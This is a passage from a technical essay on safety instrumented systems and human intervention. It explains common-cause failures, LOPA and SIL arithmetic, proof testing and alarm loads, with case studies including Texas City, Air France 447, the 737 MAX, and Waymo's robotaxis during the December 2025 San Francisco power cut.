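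Power and air supplies are easy to overlook because they seldom appear on the same drawing as the sensors. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a control system's needs include electricity, instrument air and surroundings it can survive, including during a fire. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of protective equipment at six Norwegian oil and gas installations, describes a shutdown during a fire in which several valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered all of them. Staff had recently overhauled it and had probably left air in the lines.

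Using a different measuring principle protects against the widest range of shared errors, but Hauge and colleagues point out that a technician who looks after many kinds of device gets less practice with each one and may make more mistakes. They consider the case for mixing principles strongest in level measurement, where the density and composition of the liquid can change, and weaker for valves and pressure sensors.

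A shutdown system can also pass only some of these checks. Siemens' *Taum Sauk Project Report* (2006) shows that the backup probes hung in a different pipe from the level sensors, but the same programmable controllers handled both the pumps' normal stops and their emergency trips. Complete independence is impossible because the control and shutdown systems share a site and usually have the same managers.

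### Barriers that need no computation

A relief valve is a disc that a spring holds shut against the pressure in a vessel. If the disc has an area of 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 500 newtons, the valve opens at

$$p = \frac{F}{A} = \frac{500}{0.001} = 500{,}000\ \text{Pa} = 5\ \text{bar}$$

whatever the control room's screens show. A rupture disc does the same by bursting, and it stays open until somebody replaces it.

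Physical barriers still have a capacity, and the designer has to match it to the worst case. Suppose the example tank has a floor area of 10 square metres. Its pump raises the water by 5 cm a minute, so it delivers about 8.3 litres a second. Water leaves an overflow opening of area $a$, with its centre a height $H$ below the surface, at roughly

$$Q = 0.6\,a\sqrt{2gH}$$

An opening 10 cm wide, centred at 4.8 m, carries 8.3 litres a second when the water is 16 cm above its centre. The level therefore settles at 4.96 m, just below the rim, however long the pump runs. If leaves block half the opening, it can carry at most 4.7 litres a second before the water reaches the rim, so the tank overflows. The tank also overflows if the owner fits a pump twice as powerful without enlarging the overflow pipe.

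A mechanical stop limits movement. A bolt that keeps the tank's inlet valve from opening beyond 50% has the same effect as a 50% limit in software, but a programming error cannot remove the bolt. A current limiter limits force, because an electric motor's turning force is proportional to its current. If a gate motor pushes with 10 newtons per ampere, a circuit that caps the current at 10 amperes caps the push at 100 newtons. If the position sensor freezes and the controller keeps trying to close the gate against an obstacle, the steady push stays at 100 newtons, though the first impact can be harder because the moving gate has momentum.

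These devices also need a safe place to discharge what they release. Water from an overflow pipe needs a drain, and gas from a relief valve needs a flare or an open space away from people. On a petrol tank, an overflow pipe that emptied into the yard would help form the vapour cloud the designer wants to avoid.

Relief valves can also fail together from a shared cause. Hauge and colleagues found 148 hidden failures among 2,356 relief valves, or about two per million hours of service, which is less than half the rate they found for level sensors. But 32 of these failures occurred in groups. Blocked exhaust lines affected five valves in one case, and in another, six neighbouring valves failed the same test and nobody recorded why.

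### Layers of protection and safety integrity levels

To decide how dependable a shutdown system has to be, engineers in the process industries often use layers of protection analysis (LOPA). Chambers, in a conference paper on the method, describes how it works under the rules of IEC 61511:

1. Take a harmful event from the site's hazard study and list what could start it.
2. Estimate how often each starting event would happen with no protection in place.
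3. Reduce that frequency for every layer of protection that might stop the event.
4. Compare the result with the highest frequency the company is prepared to accept. If the result is higher, improve the protection and calculate again.

For one starting event with frequency $f_0$, and independent layers that fail when needed with probabilities $P_1, P_2, \dots$, the frequency of the harmful event is

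$$f = f_0 \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots$$

Suppose the gauge of an invented petrol tank sticks during a filling once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. A high-level alarm with its own sensor alerts an operator, who fails to stop the filling one time in ten. Together they would allow 0.02 overflows a year. If the company accepts one overflow in 10,000 years, the automatic shutdown may fail with a probability of at most

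$$P = \frac{0.0001}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.005$$

IEC 61511 groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SIL). The bands below apply to systems that act only when something goes wrong. Knowt's study notes *Safety Instrumented Systems* also list them. The hypothetical tank needs SIL 2.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | The system reduces the frequency by a factor of |
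|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so using a sensor advertised as SIL 2 does not by itself make the shutdown SIL 2.

LOPA's main merit is that it makes an analyst write down each assumption, but a wrong assumption still makes the result wrong. If the operator's alarm uses the stuck gauge, it will stay silent, and the analyst must not count it. Without the alarm, the overflow frequency is ten times the target. The starting frequency matters just as much. Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times in about 15 weeks, a rate of about 50 a year. With a starting frequency of 50 a year instead of 0.2, the same alarm and shutdown would allow an overflow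 about once in 40 years.

British fuel companies had to complete such assessments by June 2007. UKOPA reports that the regulators reviewed a sample and found fundamental errors. Fuel-tank studies in those years were known to treat the links between the starting event and the layers of protection inconsistently.

### Failure on demand for one device and for two

A float switch can seize up without anyone noticing, because it does nothing on an ordinary day. Staff find such a failure only when they test the switch or when the water reaches it. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of these undetected dangerous failures and $T$ the time between tests. At a time $t$ after a test, the probability that the device has failed is about $\lambda t$. The average over the whole interval is the probability of failure on demand:

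$$P_1 = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), this is about 0.0044.

Now add a second identical device, either of which can stop the pump. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages to

$$P_2 = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 0.00003$$

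On paper, the second device has made the protection about 170 times better. But some failures hit both devices together. If $\beta$ is the fraction of a device's failures that the other one shares, the formula becomes

$$P_2 \approx \beta\,\frac{\lambda T}{2} + \frac{\left[(1-\beta)\lambda T\right]^2}{3}$$

For $\beta$ = 10%, the first term is 0.00044 and the second is 0.00002. Shared failures therefore account for about 95% of the total, and the second device improves protection about tenfold. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller versions of these formulas, with terms for repair times and for failures that the device's self-tests detect.

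| Arrangement | All failures independent | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Either of two | 0.00003 | 0.00046 |
| Two out of three | 0.00008 | 0.00050 |
| Any of three | 0.0000002 | 0.00044 |

A third identical sensor adds almost nothing to safety, because the shared term stays at 0.00044 regardless of the number of sensors. A second sensor of a different type would help more. If it shared only 2% of its failures with the first, the pair's probability of failure would be about 0.0001, a quarter of the lowest probability possible with identical sensors. Halving the test interval also halves the shared term, provided the test can detect the shared fault.

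The formula somewhat understates the benefit of the third sensor, because it treats every shared failure as disabling all the sensors at once. In practice, one cause may disable two sensors and leave the third working.

### Shared failures in the field

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records with staff from the six installations to measure $\beta$. They found 54 hidden failures among 346 level sensors. Thirteen of these failures came from three events that each affected more than one sensor. In the largest event, nine sensors gave wrong levels because their measuring principle did not suit the liquids in the vessels. In another, two sensors had wrong values in their data sheets. A second sensor of the same type would not have helped in either case.

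The estimate of $\beta$ depends on how failures are counted. Thirteen failures out of 54 gives 24%, but counting each event as only two failures gives 13%. The researchers settled on 15% for all process sensors, compared with the 6% assumed in the industry's 2013 handbook. Their estimates were at least 1.5 times the handbook's for every type of equipment they assessed, and more than double for most.

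For a pair of these level sensors with yearly tests, the change from 6% to 15% doubles the probability of failure on demand, from 0.0016 to 0.0032. The 15% is an average across very different sites; for shutdown valves, the estimates ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. The method may also overstate the risk for a particular pair, because it includes simultaneous failures of similar devices even when they belonged to different safety functions. These figures are too uncertain for their second digit to be reliable, but the industry's older assumptions look too optimistic.

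Valves can contribute more to shutdown failures than sensors. The same study recorded 279 hidden failures of shutdown valves in 25.2 million hours. With yearly tests, that gives one valve a probability of failure on demand of about 0.048. Small failure probabilities along a chain roughly add up, so a shutdown made of the float switch and one such valve would fail about once in 19 demands. A second float switch would hardly change that. The requirement for the invented petrol tank was at most one failure in 200 demands. Two valves in series, with the 12% of shared failures that the study suggests for valves, reduce the valves' part to 0.008, which is still too high. If staff also test the whole chain every three months, the total falls to about 0.003, which meets the requirement.

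The figure for valves probably overstates the risk in a slow process, because more than half of the failures were valves that did close, but too slowly. Such a delay could be serious for a gas leak but harmless for a tank that takes an hour to fill.

### How protection decays

All these figures assume that the shutdown system is switched on, correctly set and properly tested. Each assumption can become false over the years, usually for a reason that seemed sensible at the time.

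A bypass disables a shutdown so that staff can repair a sensor or start up the plant. While bypassed, the shutdown is certain to fail if it is needed. Bypassing a single device for one week a year therefore adds 1/52, or 0.019, to its probability of failure on demand, more than four times the 0.0044 it had before. Reviewers should ask for the bypass log, where each entry should give a reason, an approval, an end time and what protected the plant in the meantime. They should then compare the log with the settings in the running system to find forgotten bypasses, which may still be open in the log or missing from it.

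To check set points, the reviewer needs the approved list of trip values, the values now in the program, and a measurement on the plant itself. The measurement is necessary because a set point may be a physical height, as with Taum Sauk's probes, as well as a number. Hauge and colleagues found three relief valves with wrongly adjusted set points at two installations.

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal failures that give no sign in normal running. When staff skip one yearly test, the interval doubles and so does the average probability of failure, to 0.0088. A poor test is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the yearly test of the float switch finds only 80% of possible faults, and the others remain until a technician replaces the switch after ten years. The average probability of failure is then

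$$0.8 \times 0.0044 + 0.2 \times 0.044 \approx 0.012$$

which has dropped from SIL 2 to SIL 1 although every box on the test sheet has a tick. A test that lifts the float by hand, for instance, will not reveal that somebody has mounted it above the rim. HSE's *Discipline guidance*, written for the regulator's assessors, expects a site's safety report to state how often staff test their shutdown systems and how they arrived at that interval.

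Testing and maintenance can cause shared failures. Hauge and colleagues describe an operator who worked on a firefighting water system and forgot to turn its nitrogen supply back on, which the valves needed to deliver water. In another case, a faulty test procedure left at least one gas detector, and possibly about ten more, miscalibrated. Some relief valves failed their tests only because the tester was supposed to hear them open and the area was too noisy.

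The most useful test record describes the device's condition as the tester found it, before any cleaning or adjustment. Staff often free a stuck valve, lubricate it and record a pass, which hides both the failure and its cause. In the Norwegian study, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later. Comparing the two test sheets would have revealed the pattern, but nobody investigated the cause after either test.

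Changes elsewhere in a plant can stop a shutdown system from working even when nobody has altered the system itself, as happened with the gas regulators in Merrimack Valley. To catch this, a reviewer can check that each job on the past year's list of completed work has a matching safety review, then walk along the pipes with the current drawings to find changes missing from the list.

#### Results of recent tests

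Norwegian offshore operators report their test results to the national regulator, Havtil. Its figures for 2025 give every installation equal weight, however many tests it carried out (Havtil, 2026).

| Equipment | Tests failed | Industry's own limit | Installations above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves on risers (pipes to the seabed) | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Valves that release gas pressure in an emergency | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
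| Relief valves | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |

The share of failed tests is the probability of failure at the end of the interval, $\lambda T$. If failures occur at a steady rate, the average probability over the interval is half that, so if 1.6% of tests fail, the probability of failure on demand is about 0.008. As in the 2015 study, valves did worse than detectors. Installations also varied widely around the averages, with almost a third exceeding the limit for emergency pressure release.

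These results are good by the standards of most industries that don't publish theirs, but they come from a strictly regulated sector. They also cover only the tests that operators carried out, so overdue tests are not counted as failures. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that safety-critical maintenance was behind schedule on several installations.

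### False trips, restarts and processes with no safe state

A shutdown system can also act when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. *PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007), a set of slides on a Norwegian calculation method, counts the lost production from these trips as well as the failures to act. Suppose each float switch gives a false signal once in 20 years. With "either of two", the pump stops needlessly about once in ten years. With "two out of three", it stops needlessly only about once in 200 years, if 10% of false signals are shared and staff repair a faulty switch within days. The probability of failure on demand barely changes, from 0.00046 to 0.00050. The third switch is therefore worth buying to avoid interrupting production, but it improves safety only to the extent that fewer false trips make staff less tempted to bypass the system.

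Stopping and restarting a plant can also cause accidents. The French Ministry of Ecology studied 325 accidents that involved the control logic, screens and operators of automated plants, and more than half happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or restarts. Most plants presumably spend far less than half their time in those phases, so an hour of maintenance or restarting is probably more dangerous than an hour of normal operation. Under HSE's guidance for assessors, a site should consider whether operating its shutdown systems could cause an accident.

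This objection applies more to frequent trips than to shutdown systems in general. If one restart in 10,000 leads to a serious accident, a needless trip every ten years adds, on average, one accident every 100,000 years, a tenth of the rate the owner of the invented petrol tank would accept. A needless trip every month adds more than one every 1,000 years, and the shutdown system might then do more harm than good. The remedy is to find out why it trips so often.

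Cost is also a fair objection, and most of it comes after the purchase. In 2025, Norwegian installations that tested their fire detectors carried out an average of 452 tests each. A small waterworks cannot keep up that much testing, and it would do better with one float switch that it tests and a correctly sized overflow pipe than with a certified system it doesn't maintain.

In a process with no simple safe state, such as a reactor that heats itself, an independent system can still help, but it has to act on the process to make it safe. *Management of critical barriers* (Roosendans, 2025) lists one operator's mandatory protections, including systems that stop a chemical reaction and systems that quickly dump a vessel's contents. Such a system needs its own supplies, such as a full tank of the chemical that stops the reaction. A loss of power does not trigger it automatically unless the designer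 uses gravity or stored pressure to drive it.

Shutting down is not a safe option for an aircraft in flight or a ventilator attached to a patient, because the function has to continue. Designers can instead add an independent backup, along with physical limits on the harm the main system can do, such as a relief valve that caps the pressure in the patient's airway. As with a second float switch, the same fault can disable both the backup and the original, so a copy with the same sensors and software gives much less protection than it appears to.

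## Relying on people to intervene

A person can also be an independent backup, but someone in a control room sees only the sensor readings. How much protection people provide depends mostly on what designers give them to work with.

### When a person counts as protection

Five conditions have to hold before a reviewer can count a person as an interception point.

| Condition | Question for a reviewer | Where it was missing |
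|---|---|---|
| A distinct signal | Would this alarm alone show that somebody has to act? | The Royal Majesty's receiver sounded for one second behind the console |
| Information from another source | If the sensor is wrong, what else will the person see? | Buncefield's level display and its alarms used the same stuck gauge |
| Enough time | Has anybody timed the whole response, including on a night shift? | The Amsterdam 737's pilots applied full thrust nine seconds after the stall warning |
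| A known action | Is there one written response, and do staff follow it? | At the French refinery in 2009, filling continued although the procedure called for stopping the pumps |
| The means to act | Can the person reach a valve or switch that works without the controller? | The gas control room for Merrimack Valley had no remote valves |

All five conditions must hold for intervention to work. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59% of the time. The response must also satisfy the same time inequality as an automatic shutdown, and people often take longer to decide what to do than to do it.

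### Credit for answering an alarm

In layers of protection analysis, an operator's response to an alarm can count as one layer. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) assumes that the operator fails one time in ten if the action is simple and well documented, the indication is clear and there are at least ten minutes to respond. The published failure probabilities it lists for that case go up to 1, which means no protection. IEC 61511 likewise limits an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk.

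EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, lets designers rely more on alarms specially engineered for safety, but advises against assuming that any operator will fail less than once in 100 times. The automatic shutdown on the hypothetical petrol tank must fail no more than once in 200 demands, so an operator could not replace it.

These credits assume the operator has time to respond to the alarm. EEMUA 191 classifies the average alarm rate per operator in steady operation as follows.

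| Average rate | Judgement |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, has similar targets. About 150 alarms a day per operator are very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 are the most one operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. Even with nothing wrong, the site with 2,000 sensors in the earlier example would produce about 170 false alarms a day from its sensor checks alone, which is more than the 150 target for one operator.

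The limits make sense as a matter of workload. If $\lambda$ alarms arrive per minute and each takes $s$ minutes to deal with, the share of the operator's time that they occupy is

$$\rho = \lambda s$$

If each alarm takes three minutes to handle, one alarm every ten minutes takes up 30% of the operator's time. One every two minutes would take up 150%, so some alarms would get no response. A daily average can hide the dangerous periods, because a serious fault tends to set off many alarms together. Twenty simultaneous alarms would take an hour to handle. An analyst who assumes the operator will fail one time in ten should therefore check which other alarms will be sounding at the same time as the one that matters.

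### Texas City, 23 March 2005

At BP's refinery in Texas City, a high-level alarm sounded ten hours before the explosion, while staff were restarting a distillation tower about 170 ft tall. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that it went off at 3:05 a.m. and that several other alarms that should have warned the operators did not sound. The night shift left the level indicator at 100% with its alarm still active, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, and at 9:52 a.m. the day shift began feeding in more liquid at 20,000 barrels a day.

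From 7:30 a.m. the level reading fell slowly towards normal, and it was still falling at the time of the explosion. CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced this to how the transmitter worked. It measured the buoyancy of a body hanging in the bottom few feet of the tower. Once liquid covered that body completely, its buoyancy depended only on the liquid's density, so the reading dropped as the liquid warmed and became less dense. Shortly after 1 p.m. the transmitter showed 7.9 ft when the true level was about 158 ft.

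The operators had a second source of information in the flow meters. The heavy liquid from the bottom of the tower did not start to flow out until about 1 p.m., so in a little over three hours the feed had added

$$\frac{20{,}000}{1{,}440} \times 188 \approx 2{,}600\ \text{barrels}$$

to a tower that holds about 3,700. But the control system showed the inflow and the outflow on different screens, and it did not calculate how much liquid was in the tower. An operator would have had to suspect the level reading first and then do the sum.

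The early alarm was also less useful than its timing suggests. The CSB found that staff often filled the tower above the level in the written procedure during startups, so a high-level alarm was routine. After it had been on for hours, it could no longer alert them to anything new.

The tower overflowed, and its relief valves sent the liquid to a drum with an open stack. CSB (2025) describes a geyser-like release from the stack, followed by explosions and fires. Fifteen workers died. The operators had hours to act and could have stopped the feed from the control room, but the reading they relied on wrongly showed the level correcting itself.

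### Air France 447, 1 June 2009

The Texas City display showed a simple but wrong picture. On Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the automation disconnected for a good reason, but the crew then faced contradictory indications (BEA final report, 2012).

Ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes in cruise at 35,000 ft. As designed, the computers detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, and switched to a control mode without the usual protection against stalling. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. In steady cruise, a pilot who kept the nose attitude and thrust roughly as they were would have had time to work out what else to do.

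The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped, although the pilot was making the stall worse, because the computers treated angle-of-attack values as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When he later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

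The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known nose attitude and thrust, but nobody called for it. BEA noted that the pilots had not practised flying manually at high altitude or using this procedure in cruise.

BEA studied 13 earlier cases of blocked probes on the same family of aircraft, in which the crews had kept control. A handover like this one does not usually lead to a crash. But the fact that crews usually succeed is a weak reason to rely on them when one failure can kill everyone on board.

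### Assumed pilot responses on the 737 MAX

MCAS could move the stabiliser in response to a single false sensor reading. In its safety assessment, Boeing counted pilots as a layer of protection, assuming they would recognise and counter the unwanted movement. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing tested that assumption. In the simulator, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots responded as expected. The engineers did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the movement in service.

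That reading also set off the stall warning that shakes the control column, and it produced alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In both accidents, the crews had to find the stabiliser problem among these other symptoms, whereas the simulator test measured how quickly pilots diagnose the same fault without these distractions.

According to the NTSB, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including better ways to validate assumed pilot responses.

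Crews also responded differently to the same fault. The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots flying the same aircraft encountered it, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A test in which a few pilots succeeded would not have shown how often others would fail. Tests of any system that relies on people should inject the fault at the sensor and let every resulting alarm sound.

### How quickly drivers take over

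Automated driving has produced the largest set of measurements of people taking control from a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or the start of a hazard.

Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation across 520 sets of conditions. The averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

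| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

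In the first row, drivers who had more time to take over used more of it. Takeover time therefore seems to be partly a choice, and some drivers who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster. A designer who adds two seconds to the warning cannot expect to gain two full seconds of safety margin, though drivers may use the extra time to understand the situation better.

These takeover times leave little margin after a collision warning. The invented car from the discussion of stopping distances, travelling at 20 m/s, covers about 54 m in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Full braking takes another 33 m, so an average takeover is fast enough only if the obstacle is at least about 88 m away. With a lorry 60 m ahead, the driver would start braking less than 6 m from it and hit it at about 18 m/s, hardly slower than with no braking.

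Averages also hide the slow drivers. Suppose a group has a mean takeover time of 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 9% of the drivers would then need more than 5 seconds, and about 1% would need more than 8 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that their own analysis reports means, while collisions come from the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

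### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 experiments took place in a real car. The others used driving simulators, where mistakes do no harm and volunteers expect something to happen during the session. Volunteers took over a full second faster the second time, which suggests that expectation and practice matter a lot. A driver on the road may face a first sensor failure after years of uneventful trips.

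The evidence has a larger gap for wrong readings, because the car asked the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 sets of conditions. If a car's forward sensor is stuck showing an empty road, nothing triggers a request, so the driver must notice the danger unaided. In the 34 sets of conditions without a request, the mean takeover time was 2.40 seconds, slightly shorter than with one, but those experiments differed in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two within the same experiment, drivers took over more than half a second sooner with a request. With or without a request, timing started at an event the experimenters had chosen, but a stuck reading may provide no such event until a collision is close.

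Experiments on monitoring come closer to this situation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated every ten minutes, they caught about four fifths. Participants who only watched the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults under both conditions.

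The participants were therefore able to detect the faults, but they turned their attention to other tasks when the automation seemed predictable. A plant operator with many duties may likewise stop watching a gauge closely if it has been right for years. The experiment probably understates the problem, because its automation failed far more often than good industrial equipment does. It also compressed into two hours a loss of vigilance that may take months to develop at work.

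### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Remote staff can fall behind when many vehicles request help at once. Waymo's driverless taxis can request advice from remote staff. They are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation first. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

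According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026), the first signals failed around noon without causing notable problems for the taxis. At about 5 p.m., the taxis' requests to staff rose well above normal, and staff took longer than usual to answer. The taxis waited for answers, and some of them waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's account therefore confirms that requests exceeded what its staff could handle promptly, but not by how much, because the company published neither the number of requests nor the number of staff on duty that night. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. in the affected area, where 829 of its vehicles operated. Some of those stops had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% ended with the taxi driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*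 (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops and exceeds the number of vehicles.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city says first responders moved stranded vehicles in at least four incidents, while Waymo knows of two. The city warns that its staff had more urgent work than recording such incidents, so its count is probably too low.

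#### Why the backlog grew

A simple model shows how staffing that works on ordinary days can fail in a power cut. Suppose a fleet has $N$ taxis, each moving taxi asks a question every $\tau$ minutes on average, and the staff can answer $C$ questions a minute. With $B$ taxis already waiting, new questions arrive at a rate of $(N-B)/\tau$. The backlog grows until this rate equals $C$, which happens at

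$$B = N - C\tau$$

Take an invented fleet of 800 taxis and 20 staff who each answer two questions a minute, so $C$ is 40. If each taxi asks once every 40 minutes, 20 questions arrive a minute and no lasting backlog forms. If dark signals shorten the interval to 16 minutes, 50 questions arrive a minute, and the backlog grows until

$$B = 800 - 40 \times 16 = 160$$

taxis are standing still, each waiting about four minutes. Doubling the staff would clear the queue, and so would software that asked half as often.

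In the language of shutdown systems, the power cut was a common cause, because it made hundreds of taxis request help at the same time, though such requests normally seem independent. Waiting is cautious for a single taxi, but when many taxis in a fleet wait, they block the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if staff treat each vehicle separately.

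Waymo's remedies mainly reduce the demand for remote staff. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that taxis there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. These changes address the cause well for power cuts, but an earthquake or a flood might lead to different requests. At a hearing in March 2026, according to KQED, the company said it can add remote staff when demand rises, but it gave no figures for additional staff.

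Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but outsiders cannot check without knowing how often the vehicles request help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo, for that figure, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

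### What people notice, and what they forget

The best argument for keeping people involved is that they can notice things no sensor was installed to detect. Staff at Taum Sauk saw high water that the display did not show, and a technician in Merrimack Valley heard gas rushing through a regulator station. They noticed these signs without anyone having predicted the fault, which a programmed check would require. A person can also combine clues from different sources, such as a strange smell and a pump that has run too long.

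The argument against relying on people to intervene dates from Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases. But people learn to handle a process by running it, so automation removes the practice they would need in an emergency. Operators also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, without having followed it closely beforehand.

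Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The study is small, but recognising failed instruments is the skill that matters most when a sensor is wrong, and practice in handling the controls would not restore it.

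People are useful as observers when they are close to the process and can look at something besides the controller's display. They are much less dependable as a last resort, when they must diagnose an unfamiliar fault within seconds. It would be better to have someone check the tank with a measuring tape every week than to require them to catch every stuck gauge from the control room.

### Displays and training that help

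In the driving studies, requests that drivers could hear or feel helped them take over faster, and so did practice. Neither helps if the system fails to detect that a person needs to intervene.

Training can make people check an automatic system more often. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but the training did not remove the risk that people would follow a wrong diagnosis. A plant can apply the method cheaply by including an unannounced false gauge reading in its simulator exercises.

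The accidents suggest more about how displays should be designed than experiments have yet confirmed. At Texas City, a screen comparing the liquid entering the tower with the liquid leaving it would have given the operators a reason to doubt the level reading. Raw readings from separate instruments, marked with their age and validity, give a person something to compare, whereas a single number does not show when its sensor has failed. More information does not always help. The 737 MAX crews faced several true symptoms of one fault, and the NTSB recommended tools to help pilots identify the failure and decide what to do first.

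## Learned controllers and AI agents in control of physical processes

After the Qantas upset, investigators could find the rule in the flight control software that had let a false angle reading through. A learned controller contains no such rule, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, that training on data has adjusted. In many systems, only the perception is learned. For example, a trained network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, and ordinary code decides when to brake.

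### What training changes

Suppose the example tank has two level sensors, and a developer trains a model to estimate the water level from both. The simplest such model is a weighted sum of the readings $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\hat{h} = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2$$

While both sensors work, their readings are equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Training may produce 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or even 3 and −2, and these models give identical results in any test on ordinary data. But if sensor 1 sticks at 3 m and the water rises to 4 m, the first model estimates 3.5 m, the second 3.1 m and the third 1 m.

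In a large network, the effect of one sensor reading depends on all the others, so developers can't read it off the weights as they could in a model with only two. They have to measure it by falsifying inputs and watching the output, and repeat the measurement after each retraining, because the new weights can be just as accurate on ordinary data but respond quite differently to a fault. A median of three sensors responds to one bad value in a known way until somebody edits the code. Developers can make a model less dependent on any single sensor by falsifying readings at random during training, though this helps mainly with the kinds of fault they thought to include.

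A trained model also produces an answer for inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the data covered levels from 2 to 4.5 m, the model still gives a valve opening at 4.9 m, and nothing in the output shows that the level was outside that range. Zheng and colleagues found that self-driving car planning methods that address physical hazards often come with formal guarantees, while methods that address unfamiliar inputs rely heavily on trial results.

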